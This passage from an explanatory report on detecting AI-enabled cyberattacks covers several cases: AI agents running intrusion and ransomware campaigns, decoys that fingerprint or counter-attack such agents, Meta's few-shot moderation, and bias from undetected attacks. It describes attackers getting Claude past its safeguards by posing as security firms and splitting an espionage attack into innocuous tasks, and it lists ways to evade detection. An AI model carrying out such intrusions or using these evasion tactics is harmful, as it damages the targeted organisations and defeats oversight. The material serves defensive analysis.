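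Investigators sometimes get this evidence only because the attacker makes a mistake. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes a campaign that the security company Unit 42 studied in 2026, in which an AI agent accidentally published its own home directory. This let investigators read the agent's settings and its conversations with language models. The attacker had tried to break into more than 460 targets, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

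Behaviour alone is weaker evidence. The security company Sysdig concluded that an AI had carried out an extortion attack partly because the attacker diagnosed a failed login, rewrote its own code and got in within 31 seconds. The code also contained plain-English explanations of each step, according to Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*. This is good evidence that a language model wrote the code, but it is less clear that no person was supervising.

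Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that collect better behavioural evidence without relying on hidden instructions. Their decoy offers credentials, but only after the visitor writes a short record explaining a change to the system. Different language models write such records differently. The researchers used the text, together with the name the model gave for itself, to identify the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify them. The test shows which of the 15 models an agent is using, but a defender would need a separate test for a person or any other model.

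NebuSec planted decoy files that run code on the attacker's machine when an AI tool opens them. This worked in 33 of 36 laboratory trials. NebuSec put the decoys on its public website on 15 November 2026 and has reported five verified sessions, two from ARTEX and three from an unidentified attack tool. A connection from inside the attacker's machine is hard to dismiss, but Pasquini and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for general use because they amount to hacking back.

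### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

Companies have also used few-shot learning at large scale outside network security. In December 2021 Meta announced that it was using a system called Few-Shot Learner to find harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram. Collecting enough labelled examples for an ordinary classifier can take months. Meta said that its system could act on a new kind of harmful post within weeks, and that it worked with text and images in more than 100 languages.

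The system had already learned from general text and from posts that Meta had labelled over several years. It could then apply a new rule from a written description, with few or no examples. One technique added a sentence such as "This is hate speech" to a post and estimated whether the sentence followed from the post. Early on, Meta used the system to find posts that discouraged people from getting COVID-19 vaccines.

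Meta's researchers published results for this technique on public text datasets, so outsiders can check those results. The claims about response time and about harmful posts on the live platforms came from Meta's own tests, which outsiders can't repeat without its private posts and labels. "Weeks instead of months" also seems to describe only the time needed to build a classifier. It doesn't include the time before somebody notices a new kind of harmful post and decides on a rule against it, which may be longer if the people posting it are avoiding attention.

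In January 2025 Meta said that its automated moderation had removed too much harmless content. It decided to limit automatic scanning to illegal and serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and to wait for user reports of less serious ones. This suggests that the false-positive rate can matter more to a company than how quickly it can build a new classifier. The announcement covered all of Meta's automated moderation, so it isn't evidence that Few-Shot Learner in particular performed badly.

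### One espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in the use of its language model, Claude, that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025). They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself, such as checking whether stolen passwords worked.

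The pattern across tasks was much more revealing. Anthropic concluded from the pace and number of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in for major decisions. This supports Schroeder de Witt's argument that an overseer may recognise an attack only after combining records. Anthropic could combine them because it saw the requests for all the targets, while each victim saw only the activity on its own network.

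Anthropic said it spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. When it published its findings in November, it said it had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and was developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The classifier update resembles the rapid response experiments, in which a filter learned from one example of each attack. But Anthropic didn't publish detection or false-positive rates for the improved classifiers, so we can't tell how much they learned from this campaign.

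The campaign involved thousands of requests but only one group of attackers, so a defender can learn a lot about that group from the requests and still know little about the next one. In the earlier shrinkage example, the variance was 1 between intruders and 4 within one intruder's samples. With those variances, a defender who uses n samples from one intruder to estimate the average of all intruders has an expected squared error of 1 + 4/n. A thousand samples reduce the error to 1.004, but no number of samples from that intruder can bring it below 1. One sample from each of ten intruders gives an error of 0.5.

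Other attackers can also learn from the published report. They could slow their requests or spread them over more accounts, although they would lose some of the speed that makes AI useful to them. They could also avoid Anthropic. The agent that Symantec captured looked for other people's exposed AI services, which gave its operators anonymity and kept them from losing their own accounts.

### Attacks missing from the records

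Field data contain only the attacks that someone found. Suppose 100 careless intruders and 100 careful ones break into networks, and defenders find 90 of the careless ones and five of the careful ones. Careless intruders then make up about 95 per cent of the recorded cases. A few-shot learner trained on tasks drawn from these cases will learn almost entirely from intruders who were already easy to find.

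If the defenders knew both detection rates, they could correct the imbalance by giving each careful intruder 18 times as much weight. But they would need to know how many careful intruders they had missed to know that they had found only 5 per cent of them. Weighting also can't help with a kind of attack they have never found.

Missing cases can also make trends misleading. Suppose investigators find 60 intrusions that lasted five days and 40 that lasted 120 days. The median dwell time is five days. If better tools then uncover another 30 of the long intrusions, the median rises to 120 days, even though the defenders have improved. Mandiant attributes the rise in its median from 11 to 14 days in 2025 largely to the number of long-hidden intrusions among its cases, and better detection of such intrusions may have contributed.

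Large samples can still miss narrow attacks. If the 11 million computers in Bilge and Dumitras's study had been a random 1 per cent of all computers, an attack on 100 computers would have had a 37 per cent chance of missing the sample completely, and an attack on ten a 90 per cent chance. The real sample wasn't random, because it included only Symantec customers, who may have been more careful than other people.

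Comparing two incomplete lists of flaws can show roughly how many are missing. By Bilge and Dumitras's count, Symantec's analysts had reported 31 zero-day flaws for 2008 to 2011, and the automated search missed 24 of them, so it found seven, or 23 per cent. If the 18 zero-days it found in total were also 23 per cent of all that existed, there were about 80. The yearly figures for the analysts' reports add up to 43 instead of 31, which would raise the estimate to about 110.

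Either number could be far off, because the calculation assumes that the search was equally likely to find flaws the analysts knew about and flaws they didn't. The search was poor at finding attacks through websites or documents, malware that changes with every copy, and attacks on very few organisations. An attack on a handful of organisations could easily be missing from both lists, which would make the true total higher. Both lists also leave out every flaw that attackers used but nobody disclosed.
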